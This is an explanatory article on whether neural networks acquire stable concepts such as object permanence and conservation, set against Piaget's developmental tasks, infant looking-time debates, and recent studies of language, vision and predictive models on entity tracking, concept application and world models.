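# Do neural networks acquire stable concepts such as object permanence and conservation?

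## Piaget's tasks, infant looking times and the networks being tested

Object permanence is the understanding that an object continues to exist when nobody can perceive it. Conservation is the understanding that a quantity, such as the number of coins in a row or the amount of water in a glass, stays the same when only its arrangement or shape changes. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) argued that children are born with neither, and that they acquire object permanence in infancy and conservation several years later. He devised short, simple tasks to show when. Researchers now give versions of those tasks to neural networks, which are programs that learn from data by adjusting many internal weights. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what a child's success or failure on the tasks proves, and the same arguments apply to the networks.

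### Searching for a hidden toy

Piaget tested object permanence by watching infants search. The researcher shows an infant an attractive toy and then covers it with a cloth. In their account of his work, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, note that before about nine months infants do not try to lift the cloth, even though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that for the infant the toy had stopped existing. He knew that infants of a few months who lose sight of a moving object look for it further along its path, but he interpreted this as the continuation of an action already under way. In his view, real permanence begins when an infant whose first action fails tries another, such as lifting a cushion, pulling it aside or groping behind it.

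Nine-month-olds can find a toy that a researcher hides at one place, A. If the researcher then hides it at a second place, B, while the infants watch, they often reach for A again. According to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, Piaget took this A-not-B error as a sign of a limited grasp of object permanence. He thought that infants stop making the error at 12 to 18 months, when they can follow moves they see, but that they cannot follow unseen moves until 18 to 24 months. For example, a researcher might put a toy in a matchbox, carry the matchbox under a pillow and secretly tip the toy out there. An older toddler who finds the matchbox empty looks under the pillow.

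### Coins, straws, clay and water

Conservation tasks follow the same procedure. The researcher shows a child two equal quantities, gets the child to agree that they are equal, changes how one looks without adding or removing anything, and then asks again whether they are equal.

The number task uses two rows of coins or counters, matched one to one, and the researcher spreads one row out. Young children say that the longer row now has more. They understand at 6 or 7 that the rows are equal however they look, according to *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*. For length, the researcher lays two straws or sticks side by side with their ends level and slides one forward. Children who do not yet conserve compare only the leading ends and say the shifted one is longer. Children pass this task at about the same age as the number task, according to Psychology Notes HQ's *Conservation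 in Psychology*.

In the liquid task, the best known, two identical glasses hold the same amount of water, and the researcher pours the water from one into a taller, narrower glass. A typical five-year-old says that the tall glass has more because the water is higher. Children usually get this right at 6 or 7. In the clay task, the researcher rolls one of two equal balls into a sausage, and most children pass at about 7. Both tasks date back to 1941, according to a book on the reading platform Perlego. Piaget and Alina Szeminska poured the liquid, while Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder reshaped the clay and then broke it into smaller pieces.

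Children grasp harder forms of conservation later. At about 9 they accept that reshaped clay keeps its weight, and at about 11 that it keeps its volume. All these ages are approximate, because individual children differ by years and countries also differ somewhat. The sequence looks similar in most cultures where psychologists have tried the tasks.

Macmillan's *Achieving conservation* explains that Piaget thought any one of three logical operations would solve the liquid problem. Identity is the thought that nobody has added or taken away any water. Compensation is the thought that the new glass is taller but also narrower. Reversibility is the thought that pouring the water back would restore the original level. A child can also give the right answer, "the same", without any of this reasoning.

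### Four stages and three claims

Piaget placed the tasks in a sequence of four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about 2, infants know the world by perceiving it and acting on it, and object permanence is the main achievement. In the preoperational stage, from about 2 to 7, children have language and symbols but tend to judge by one striking dimension, such as height. In the concrete operational stage, which runs from 6 or 7 to about 11 according to the science-education site Science Buddies, children reason logically about things in front of them, and conservation is the main achievement. In the formal operational stage, from about 12, they begin to reason abstractly and hypothetically.

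Stage theory, the view that thinking develops through qualitatively different periods in a fixed order, contains three claims that a researcher can test separately.

- The order is fixed. No child should conserve liquid before searching for hidden toys.
- The change is abrupt and qualitative. A graph of success against age should show a step, and a child past the step should reason in a new way, not in the old way with fewer slips.
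- Abilities hang together. Children should pass tasks that need the same operations at about the same time, and the abilities of one stage should support those of the next, so that a gap early on would cause trouble later.

Some of these claims have held up better than others. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) reports that researchers could not agree on the ages at which abilities appear, which led even theorists sympathetic to Piaget to drop the word "stage". It also finds general support in the modern literature for the idea that children learn simple abilities first and build complex ones on top of them. The claim that abilities appear in a certain order can therefore hold even if development has no sharp steps. The claim that abilities develop together looks weaker, because children acquire conservation of number and conservation of volume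 some four or five years apart.

### Looking longer at an impossible event

Infants might fail Piaget's search task because they plan poorly, even if they understand that the hidden toy still exists. They must move the cloth before they can grasp the toy, and infants begin to combine actions in this way only at about nine months. Baillargeon and colleagues therefore wanted a test in which the infant only had to look.

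Their method is now called violation of expectation. The researcher shows an infant a possible event and a matched impossible one, measures how long the infant looks at each, and takes longer looking at the impossible event as evidence that the infant expected something else. Baillargeon and colleagues first habituated 21 infants, with a mean age of 5 months and 12 days, to a wooden screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, repeating the movement until looking time had dropped by half. They then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen hid the box but swung through the full 180 degrees, then returned to reveal the box intact. The researchers created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical display without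 a box.

The design is clever because the two hypotheses predict opposite results. An infant for whom the hidden box no longer exists sees only a moving screen. The 180-degree swing is already familiar and the 120-degree swing is new, so this infant should look longer at the 120-degree swing, which is the possible event. An infant who knows that the box is still there, and that solid things do not pass through each other, should look longer at the impossible event. The infants looked longer at the impossible event (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004), and did so on all three pairs of trials.

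To check whether infants simply prefer larger swings, the team ran 22 other infants through the same procedure with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it. These infants showed no overall preference (p = 0.42). The team concluded that five-month-olds understand that a hidden object continues to exist, about four months before Piaget's infants began to search. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) used a similar screen with even younger infants, and psychologists commonly cite it as evidence of object permanence at three and a half months.

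Findings in such young infants encouraged the hypothesis of core knowledge, which Elizabeth Spelke has done most to develop. It holds that humans and other animals are born with systems for representing objects, number, space and agents. Luo and colleagues add that this knowledge appears too early to come from language, though some psychologists think infants learn it very quickly rather than being born with it.

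Critics have answered that looking time measures something cheaper than a concept. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put the objection into algebra. They treat looking time as a general level L plus or minus three effects. CS is the effect of a change in the screen's rotation since habituation, and it counts as plus CS if the rotation has changed and minus CS if it has not. CB does the same for the presence of the box. P is the effect of impossibility, added for an impossible event and subtracted for a possible one. For infants habituated to the 180-degree swing without a box, as in 1985, this gives:

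- impossible event: L − CS + CB + P
- possible event: L + CS + CB − P

The difference between the two is 2P − 2CS. It is positive if P is positive, which is the object-permanence interpretation, but also if P is zero and CS is negative. A negative CS means that infants still prefer the familiar rotation because they have not finished processing it. The 1985 test trials cannot distinguish between these cases.

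Bogartz and colleagues therefore varied the habituation event as well. They habituated 36 infants, a third to the plain 180-degree swing, a third to the swing that stopped at the box and a third to the swing that seemed to pass through it. Every infant then saw all three events plus a 120-degree swing with no box. If infants look longer at an event because it is impossible, they should do so whichever event they were habituated to. Bogartz and colleagues found instead that looking depended on how each test event related to the habituation event. In a second experiment, 52 infants saw a swing without a box on either three or seven trials, and those with fewer trials were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that the 1985 experiment should not count as evidence of object permanence in young infants.

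That verdict seems too strong, because the 1985 control experiment counts against it. The infants who saw the box off to one side had also grown used to the 180-degree swing, in almost the same number of trials (7.32 on average, against 7.35). A lingering preference for the familiar should have made them look longer at the 180-degree event too, but overall they did not. The preference may still have had some effect, since on the first pair of trials, infants who saw the 180-degree event first looked longer at it.

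Later experiments have not removed this doubt. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, some infants saw something new while others saw an object that had impossibly changed identity. Both groups looked longer than they had at the end of habituation, and the increases did not differ significantly. The infants who saw the impossible switch also made more social looks on the first test trial than on the last habituation trial, so social looking may detect what looking time misses. Pupil size is another possible measure, but it suggests that infants spontaneously represent hidden objects only at a much later age, as reported in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the cause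 of longer looking as still "hotly debated".

Estimates of when infants acquire a single concept thus range from three to eighteen months, depending on whether the researcher measured gaze, reaching or pupil size. The measures can disagree even when the infants are nearly the same age. Eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong hiding place, but nine-month-olds reach into the wrong place themselves.

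### The naughty teddy

Researchers also disagree about conservation, but over how the child is questioned rather than what is measured. James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected that Piaget's script misleads children. An adult deliberately spreads out a row of counters, then repeats a question the child has just answered. A child might reasonably infer that the change matters, or that the first answer was wrong.

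In 1974 they changed only how the row came to be rearranged. In one condition the experimenter rearranged it, as Piaget had. In the other, a glove puppet, a "naughty teddy", escaped from his box and messed up the counters. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* stresses that the structure of the task stayed the same. According to Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation (AQA GCSE Psychology)*, a revision guide for schools, 62% of the children conserved after the teddy's intervention, compared with 16% after the experimenter's.

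JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory methods, presents a version from the University of Louisville for children aged 4 to 6, using a row of red tokens and a row of blue ones. The gap there was just as wide, with 62% correct after an accidental change and 12% after a deliberate one. JoVE notes that many children still struggled when the change was accidental, so a misleading question cannot fully explain their errors.

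Other work also suggests that the questioning itself affects the answers. Researchers have found that asking the same question twice leads young children to change their answer. Wolof adolescents in Senegal appeared not to understand conservation of liquid under the standard procedure, but they showed that they did when the researcher presented the questions as a lesson in what the words for "more" and "the same" mean. They may have done worse under the standard procedure because Wolof speakers outside school rarely ask questions whose answers they already know.

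However, the teddy only moves the counters around, so "the same" is always the correct answer. A child who said it out of distraction or habit would score as well as one who understood.

### Five kinds of network

The networks that researchers have tested differ in what their training rewards, and this limits which of the tasks each can attempt.

A language model learns from text to assign a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Later training usually rewards answers that people prefer or that an automatic check confirms. Researchers can tell the model a story about a ball that someone moves from a box to a bag, then question it much as they would question an older child, or read the probabilities it gives to "box" and "bag".

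A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video frames as input. It still learns mainly to predict text, using the images as context. Its visual input makes it well suited to the conservation tasks with coins and poured water. Luo and colleagues describe a large set of tests that turn classic developmental tasks into images and videos for VLMs.

A predictive video model learns by filling in missing parts of a video, either as pixels or in a learned representation that omits much of the detail. It cannot process questions in words, so researchers show it matched possible and impossible clips and measure the error in its predictions of what happens next. They can compare this error, or surprise score, between clips as they would compare an infant's looking times.

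A video generator produces footage from a written description or an opening image. Many generators learn by removing noise added to real clips. A researcher can request a scene in which a ball rolls behind a wall, then check whether the same ball comes out on the other side.

A reinforcement-learning agent acts, usually in a simulated world, and learns to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible. The researcher hides something rewarding and watches where the agent goes. This is the closest test to Piaget's, in which he hid a toy under a cloth, and it has the same weakness, because an agent that has kept track of the object can still fail by moving or planning badly.

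## What it takes to have a concept and not only pass its test

In the naughty-teddy experiment, "the same" was always the right answer, so a child could pass without understanding conservation. Any test that a network can pass without having the concept shares this weakness. Before running a test, a researcher has to decide what a child or network with the concept could do that one without it could not.

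To have a stable concept, a system has to meet four requirements. Its answers must stay the same when irrelevant features change, and they must change when the relevant feature does. It must also be able to apply the concept in different formats, such as words, pictures or video, and draw further conclusions from it. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so each needs its own test.

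### Four requirements

Invariance means giving the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. If a network has learned that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change how many there are, it should also answer correctly for blue buttons, for a vertical row, and when the question is "Does either row have more?" instead of "Are the rows equal?" Harder tests use changes that can lead to opposite wrong answers. Water reaches a higher level in a tall, narrow glass and a lower one in a wide dish, so a network that judges by height will answer "more" after someone pours the water into the glass and "less" after they pour it into the dish.

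Sensitivity means giving a different answer when the quantity actually changes. Suppose a researcher spreads out a row of six coins and slips one up her sleeve. The row is now longer but has fewer coins, so a child who answers "the same" is wrong, and so is a child who judges by length and answers "more". Object permanence needs the same kind of test. A marble left under a cloth will still be there in an hour, but an ice cube left under a cloth in a warm room will have melted, so a network that gives the same answer for both has only learned a rule about things under cloths.

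Transfer across formats is harder to test fairly. A story may state that Anna pours "all the water" into a tall glass, but a network shown a silent video must detect that she spilled none. Infants do not pass this test reliably either, since measures of their looking and reaching can give different results. Some networks also cannot use certain formats. A predictive video model cannot answer in words, but this is not evidence against its grasp of objects.

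The last requirement is being able to use the concept in further inferences. For example, if the amount of water has not changed, pouring it back will restore the old level, and a jug that filled three cups before will fill three cups again. Harder inferences combine the concept with other knowledge. In the experiment with the swinging screen, predicting that the screen will stop requires knowing both that the box still exists and that objects are solid.

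Simple programs can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. A program that always prints "the same" has perfect invariance but no sensitivity. A program that reports a change whenever enough pixels differ will catch the stolen coin, but it will also report a change when the researcher spreads the coins out. A program that counts coins in photographs could pass both tests and still fail when the coins are described in a story. A program that stores the last known place of every object could answer "Where is the box?" without predicting that the screen will hit it.

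### Scoring matched pairs

Researchers can test invariance and sensitivity together by pairing each conservation item with a non-conserving control, in which the quantity changes. ConservationBench, a benchmark for vision-language models, pairs its items this way. Strict pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the network gets both the item and its control right.

A test might have 100 such pairs, with three possible answers to each question: the first quantity is larger, the second is larger, or they are the same.

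| Strategy | Conservation items | Controls | Average | Strict pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "the same" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess independently | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Track the quantity in 40 pairs, answer "the same" in the other 60 | 100% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Track the quantity with 90% accuracy on each item, errors independent | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The guesser's strict score is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and the good tracker's is 0.9 × 0.9. The program that always answers "the same" ignores the question, yet its average accuracy is almost 17 points higher than the guesser's. Its strict score is zero, below the 11.1% expected from guessing, which shows that it has a default answer and doesn't just lack knowledge. A partial default can be hard to see from average accuracy, as in the third row, where a system scores a respectable 70% but follows the quantity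 in fewer than half the pairs.

The 81% assumes that the errors are independent. If ten of 100 pairs are so blurred that the tracker fails both the item and its control, it scores 90% on items, controls and pairs alike. If it has the same accuracies on items and controls but its errors never fall in the same pair, it scores 80% on the pairs. In general, with accuracies a and b, strict accuracy lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b.

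A network could get a perfect strict score by counting both rows after the researcher has moved them, without understanding that spreading coins cannot change their number. A researcher could prevent this by covering the row before spreading it, so that the network has to reason from what happened to the coins. Tests with liquid are less open to this shortcut because liquid can't be counted.

### Thoughts that come in families

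Long before these benchmarks, philosophers argued that having a concept requires being able to use it in more than one setting. Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, under which someone who can think that the ball is red and that the cup is heavy must also be able to think that the ball is heavy and that the cup is red. If they could not, there would be little reason to credit them with separate ideas of balls and heaviness.

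In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used a similar observation to argue against connectionism, the view that the mind works like a neural network, made of simple connected units. They compared learning English from a phrase book with learning it as a native speaker. Someone who memorises a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" always understands "the girl loves John" too.

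Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and explain it by structure. If both sentences consist of the same words in the same kinds of slot, a speaker who knows the words and the slots understands both. They apply the same reasoning to thought. Nobody can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must also be made of the same parts. They expect the same of animals, and would find it very odd if a researcher could train an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never train it to choose the reverse. In their view, connectionist networks provide no such parts, so a network could have any collection of unrelated abilities. They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps as the hardware on which a system of structured symbols runs.

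Connectionists disputed the premise about parts. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous attempts to represent structure inside networks, and argued that structure therefore could not be what divided the two camps. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models built to meet the challenge, including ones by Pollack, Smolensky and Chalmers, but finds it generally unclear whether they do. One difficulty is that the challenge poses a dilemma. A network that is not systematic fails to explain thought, but if it is systematic because it has structured symbols inside, Fodor and Pylyshyn can claim it as an implementation of their own theory.

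That second outcome would be bad for connectionism as a rival theory, but it would be good evidence that the network has the concept. So the argument is more useful for designing tests than for proving that networks must fail. A network that predicts the amount of water stays the same when it is poured from a wide glass into a narrow one should predict the same when it is poured from a narrow glass into a wide one. If it predicts that a ball persists behind a cup, it should also predict that a cup persists behind a ball. A system with only one ability from such a pair has something closer to a memorized response than a concept.

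### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do when they try to use that knowledge. English speakers sometimes blurt out "I swimmed yesterday", although they know the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, unlike psychologists who study infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Poor control of their hands explains the dropping better than ignorance does.

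People make some of the same errors as neural networks when the two are tested under more similar conditions. Engineers can make a vision network label a photograph of a cat as a dog with changes too slight for people to notice. Some researchers took this as a sign that networks process images in an utterly different way. One team then looked for changes that also worked on networks that viewed the picture through a simulated human retina. Those changes added doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog. Networks had also labelled meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles and school buses, but they had no option to answer "none of these". When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from the network's labels, people's choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict.

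Some failures remain even after allowing for such limits. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another or whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. The experimenters had ruled out poor acuity, and there were only two possible answers, so Firestone accepts this as a real difference from people. These networks predate today's vision-language models, so their failure does not establish what newer models can do. But it shows why Piaget's first question matters, because a network that cannot recognize that two quantities start out equal cannot show that it understands conservation.

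The way a question is asked can also hide what a model knows. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in 13 openly available language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For word prediction, the less demanding test measured the probability a model gave to the last word of a passage. The more demanding test asked the model what word was most likely to come next and then measured the probability it gave to the right one, so the model also had to interpret a question. For number puzzles, the paper compared writing out the answer with choosing from a list.

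The less demanding method usually gave better results, and its advantage tended to be larger in smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for word prediction (p = 0.005), number puzzles (p = 0.009) and, less convincingly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for trick questions such as how much a coat costs if a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, on word prediction and number puzzles, and the less demanding method revealed each ability earlier. A small model that fails a question about hidden toys may therefore have the concept but be unable to handle the way the question is asked. This explanation is less plausible for large models, at least when the question format is simple.

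Passing a test can also mislead, because a network may have relied on a shortcut, a cue that earns a good score without the concept the test is meant to measure. For example, image-recognition networks shown a cat with an elephant's skin have often answered "elephant", because texture had been enough to identify the animals in their training pictures. Firestone notes that networks came to rely on shape when researchers trained them on pictures in which texture no longer revealed the answer. They had been able to learn shape before, but their earlier training had not required it. Other researchers have looked for shortcuts in vision-language models with a technique called concept hacking, which changes the one relevant detail of a scene and leaves the rest alone.

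Addressing one of these worries can make the other worse. Cutting the options from three to two makes a question easier to answer, but it also raises a guesser's score from 33.3% to 50% on single items and from 11.1% to 25% on strict pairs. A fair test needs both simple questions and matched controls.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so a good definition seems like strong evidence of understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same holds for language models. They start from the premise that an exam samples only a few of the possible questions about a concept, which works for people because they misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all her haikus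 wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and they call the correct interpretation f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no human can answer correctly unless their interpretation is f*. If a language model can have interpretations that humans can't, it may answer the whole keystone correctly and still differ from f* elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages with nothing behind their façades.

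In Piaget's conservation tasks, a child who says the amount of water is the same and explains that nobody added any almost certainly understands conservation, because children who don't understand it rarely talk like that. A language model may give the same explanation because its training data included a psychology textbook that contains it, so its answer is weaker evidence that it has the concept.

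The experiment covered 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. It tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined every concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to classify examples, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Their error rate on classification was about 27.5%, which the team reported as 0.55 after doubling it so that 1 would mean guessing. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

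A model might instead have a consistent but wrong interpretation. To check, the team had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is full agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 but failed more of the editing tasks than GPT-4o (52% against 35%), so a model can be consistent and still often be wrong.

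There is good evidence that a correct definition did not guarantee correct use in these models. Requiring some correct classifications as well as a definition brought only modest improvement. It is less clear how far the models differ from people, because the main comparison has no group of people doing the same tasks, though the team gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. Some items also leave room for disagreement, such as the internet forum posts that experts labelled for psychological biases. All seven models now have successors, so their error rates should not be taken as those of current models.

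### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of the planets very accurately, but he could not explain them. Isaac Newton's laws later explained them and also worked on problems that had nothing to do with orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned the laws that explain them.

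Researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the positions so far, and its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had never seen (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had worked out this law should need very few examples. But when the researchers provided 1% of the true forces for our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

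Next they trained the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. A network given only positions therefore has little evidence of the mass, while the comparison model was given it. But distance can be calculated directly from positions, and three of the five formulas still do not contain it. The network seems to have learned rules that work for predicting positions and not much else.

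Vafa and colleagues also developed a general test, the inductive bias probe, which turns invariance and sensitivity into measurements. A researcher first specifies the true state of some simple world, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board. The researcher then trains the network briefly on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on that state, and compares its predictions for new inputs:

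- R-IB measures how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction.
- D-IB measures how often two inputs with different states get different predictions.

A network that always gives one answer scores perfectly on R-IB and fails on D-IB, just like the program that always prints "the same". The team applied the probe to networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transformer's preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, where 1 is perfect. When the team trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had kept roughly as much information about the board as their original task required.

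A network may also track hidden objects only for as long as its training requires. If the balls in its training clips disappear behind walls for half a second, nothing in the training rewards tracking them for longer than that.

The orbit network was small and had learned only about orbits. Its failure shows that a network can predict very accurately without learning the underlying law, but not that prediction never leads to the law. Vafa and colleagues cite a network that did recover Newton's law of gravity after its designers had built his laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the reason for the transformer's failure as still unclear.

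### One problem in two settings

Researchers have also looked for a general model behind a language model's answers about people. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do from what they believe and want. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) examined whether GPT-4o applied one coherent set of principles in different settings, rather than whether it could score well on the usual benchmarks. In November 2024 they tested the May 2024 version on two sets of short scenarios, in which each combination of beliefs, desires and facts in one set had an exact counterpart in the other. In one set, a character who likes or dislikes certain fruits chooses between a nearby box and a basket about 50 steps away. In the other, a character at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90.

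In both worlds, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning that took account of beliefs, desires and costs. But its predictions in one world correlated only moderately with its predictions in the other (r = 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation). It also did poorly when Muchovej and colleagues asked it to infer what the character must believe or want from the choice the character made. When they fed the inferred beliefs and desires back in, these often failed to produce that choice.

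In the fruit world, too, always answering "the box" would be right in 85% of cases, but GPT-4o did more than repeat that answer. The correlation of 0.48 is harder to interpret. Muchovej and colleagues expected something close to 1, but a sensible person might not find a short walk and an 85-minute wait equally inconvenient. That difference cannot explain the contradictions within a single world, so they are better evidence than the correlation that GPT-4o lacked a coherent model. The team tested no other language model.

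## Language models that track hidden objects in text

A language model cannot see any of the objects in a story. Suppose it reads that Anna put a marble in a box and closed the lid, and a page later it is asked where the marble is. If the model treats the marble as something that lasts, it should keep answering that the marble is in the box until somebody moves it, however many sentences about other things come in between.

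A language model can appear to grasp object permanence in three ways. It can state that hidden objects still exist, answer questions about a familiar story in which an object is hidden, or track a hidden object's location through a long series of moves. Only the third is good evidence that the model grasps object permanence.

A language model can easily state the principle of object permanence, because textbooks, parenting guides and encyclopedias all explain that a ball still exists after it rolls under the sofa. The model may still misapply the principle, since Mancoridis and colleagues found that the tested models often misapplied concepts that they had defined correctly.

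Familiar stories are poor tests of whether a model tracks hidden objects. Books retell Piaget's experiments, often with the right answer in the next sentence, so a model could repeat the answer from its training text. Changing the names of the child and the toy hardly changes the story. Common patterns in ordinary writing can also give away the answer. Kim and Schuster (2023) point out in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* that eggs often end up in a bowl, so a model can guess where the eggs are without following the recipe.

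Memorizing examples is little help to a model with a long series of moves, because there are so many possible series. Three cups allow three different swaps, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible series of 12 swaps. Five cups allow ten different swaps, which makes 10¹², or a trillion, possible series of the same length.

### Seven boxes

A test with many moves can still be easy if its designers are careless. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave networks descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix and drain. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact from a network's internal activity, and it correctly identified the contents of 75–76% of the beakers.

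Kim and Schuster reanalysed this result and found that the probe succeeded almost entirely on easy cases. Each instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the answers were the same as the beaker's starting contents. Many other beakers ended up empty, often after an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which is enough to determine the answer. These two kinds of cases made up 87.6% of the test. The probe was right on 86.8% of them and on only 3.1% of the rest.

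Kim and Schuster designed a replacement without these hints. A passage describes seven numbered boxes, each holding up to three objects from a list of 100 common nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain". Up to 12 operations then put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 4 contains". It gets credit only if it names every object in the box and no others. A program chose the contents and operations at random, so knowing where people usually keep such objects did not help. One version also included operations that move everything in one box to another without naming the objects, so the model had to work out which objects were moved.

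Of the now-dated models that Kim and Schuster tested without further training, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series could track boxes whose contents had changed. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's smaller Flan-T5 models could not. Kim and Schuster suspected that GPT-3.5 did better because it had trained on large amounts of computer code, in which variables often change value. With Shubham Toshniwal, they later ran the task on open models and reported support for this idea in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024).

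### Keys, coins and cathedrals

Lists of numbered boxes read more like a program than a story, and few people could follow 12 operations without pen and paper. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) therefore wrote templates for short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Mia puts a pen in a box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

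Drożdż and Heilbron asked the models where an object was and also compared the probabilities the models gave to two continuations, one in which Mia later takes the coin from the basket and one in which she takes it from somewhere else. They gave the four easier levels to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task. The rest got 75.3% right when they wrote the answer and 79.3% when they chose between two. Accuracy on written answers fell from 87.2% at the simplest level to 65.0% at the fourth.

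On the comparison of probabilities, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy in the open Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters already matched human performance. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both released in 2024 and since followed by newer versions, stayed near 100% at every level, including the fifth.

Earlier studies using the box task had put the threshold far higher. They found robust tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and a great deal of code in their training data. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that those requirements came from the artificial task, not from tracking itself. They cannot say whether code is necessary, because both open model families they studied, Pythia and OLMo 2, had some code in their training data.

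The stories are also easier because every move names the object and its destination, so a reader can locate the coin from the last sentence that moves it and ignore the rest. Listing what is in Box 4 requires combining information from several sentences. The small models may therefore be good at finding one sentence but unable to combine several. The comparison with people is also uneven, because a transformer has access to every word of the story while it answers, whereas a person under time pressure has to remember it.

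The experiment rules out the possibility that the models were guessing from where objects are usually kept. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the keys and coins with made-up words such as "pothlard" and with things that don't belong in a drawer, such as a cathedral or justice. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points, although the models gave these stories far lower probabilities.

### How a model looks up what a cup contains

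Scores alone cannot show how a model arrives at an answer, so other researchers have examined models' internal computations. A transformer turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and revises those lists layer by layer. Within a layer, a step called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The later token has a query, q, and each earlier token has a key, k. The larger the product q·k, the more information passes from that earlier token to the later one.

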